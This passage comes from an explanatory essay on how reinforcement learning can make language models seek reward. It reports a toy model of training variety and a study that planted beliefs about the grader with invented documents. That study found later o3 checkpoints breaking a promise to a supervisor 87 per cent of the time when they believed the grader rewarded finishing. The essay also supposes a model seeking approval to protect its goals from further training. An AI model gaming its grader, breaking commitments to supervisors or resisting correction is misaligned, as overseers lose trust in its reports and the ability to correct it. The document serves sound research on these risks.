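Varied training can reverse the result. Suppose there are N environments, and that both reasoning about reward and skill at it carry over fully from one to another, while local skill doesn't carry over at all. Every environment adds to the same push on p, which becomes 0.002N, but L in each environment still gets only its own 0.24. Local skill still wins with ten environments. With 120, the two pushes start out equal, and reward-seeking then takes over because training in any environment improves R in all of them. If p started at 0.001, this would take about ten times as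 many environments. *Physics of RL* also finds, in simulations with less tidy assumptions, that the rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more variety it needs to win.

Mallen and Shlegeris reach a similar conclusion without the equations. Whenever a model meets a new kind of task, its narrow drives don't fit, and training strengthens whatever general motive leads to the right actions. They compare this to language models, which learn general patterns because these help predict many texts, while a memorised passage helps predict only one.

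If this is right, the usual remedy for proxies, more varied training, has a limit. Adding varied mazes taught the mouse to follow the cheese because no simple proxy worked in all of them. But for a model that understands grading, "do what the grader rewards" also works in every maze, so adding more variety doesn't rule it out.

*Physics of RL* warns against taking the details seriously until someone tests them. It assumes that every attempt either clearly involves reasoning about reward or clearly doesn't, that benefits from different environments simply add up, and that what a model learns about a task without thinking about reward doesn't help it when it does think about reward. The last assumption is especially doubtful, since a model that has learned to program will program better whatever its motive. The essay proposes testing the idea on small language models in which researchers could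 set the advantage of reward-seeking and measure how well it transfers.

A simpler equation has had some success with real training runs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how reinforcement learning changes a language model's behaviours from how common a behaviour is beforehand and how much more reward it earns. Its formula for the speed of change contains the same product as the first gradient above, p(1 − p) times the difference in reward. Using both quantities gave better predictions than using the starting frequency alone, and the report compares predicted with actual gains across 318 runs. But the equation leaves out improving skill and transfer between environments, the parts of the toy model that make variety matter.

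### What happened during one model's training

A reward-seeker and a model that shares its developers' aims behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented articles and papers in which the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite, and a second copy on similar documents with the two preferences swapped. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows whose wishes the model follows. Simply telling the model what the grader wants works less well, because capable models may disbelieve the statement or recognise the test.

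They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a stage of reinforcement learning that trained its abilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds it can't finish the task without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task (per cent) | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty (per cent) |
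|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40 | 24 |
| Later in training | 87 | 9 |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. It also tended to grow across 14 coding tests in which the disputed preferences were harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more obedient in general. OpenAI had already reported that, during the same kind of training, o3 reasoned more and more about how its tasks were graded.

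This is the direction Christiano predicted, and ordinary reinforcement learning produced it through local steps. Greedy search did not keep the model following whatever it had followed earlier. But the result doesn't meet Turner's definition, because the model broke its promise in order to finish the task and didn't tamper with the reward itself. The result also comes from a single training run. Nobody varied the number of environments, so the run can't test the toy model's main prediction.

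*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, cites signs of something similar at Anthropic, where a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of the grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. This doesn't show that the model acted on that awareness.

Højmark and colleagues' method can't show whether a model that follows the grader has kept its early proxy. The model might value approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to protect some other goal from further training. The method gives the same result in both cases, but the model would still have its proxy only in the second.
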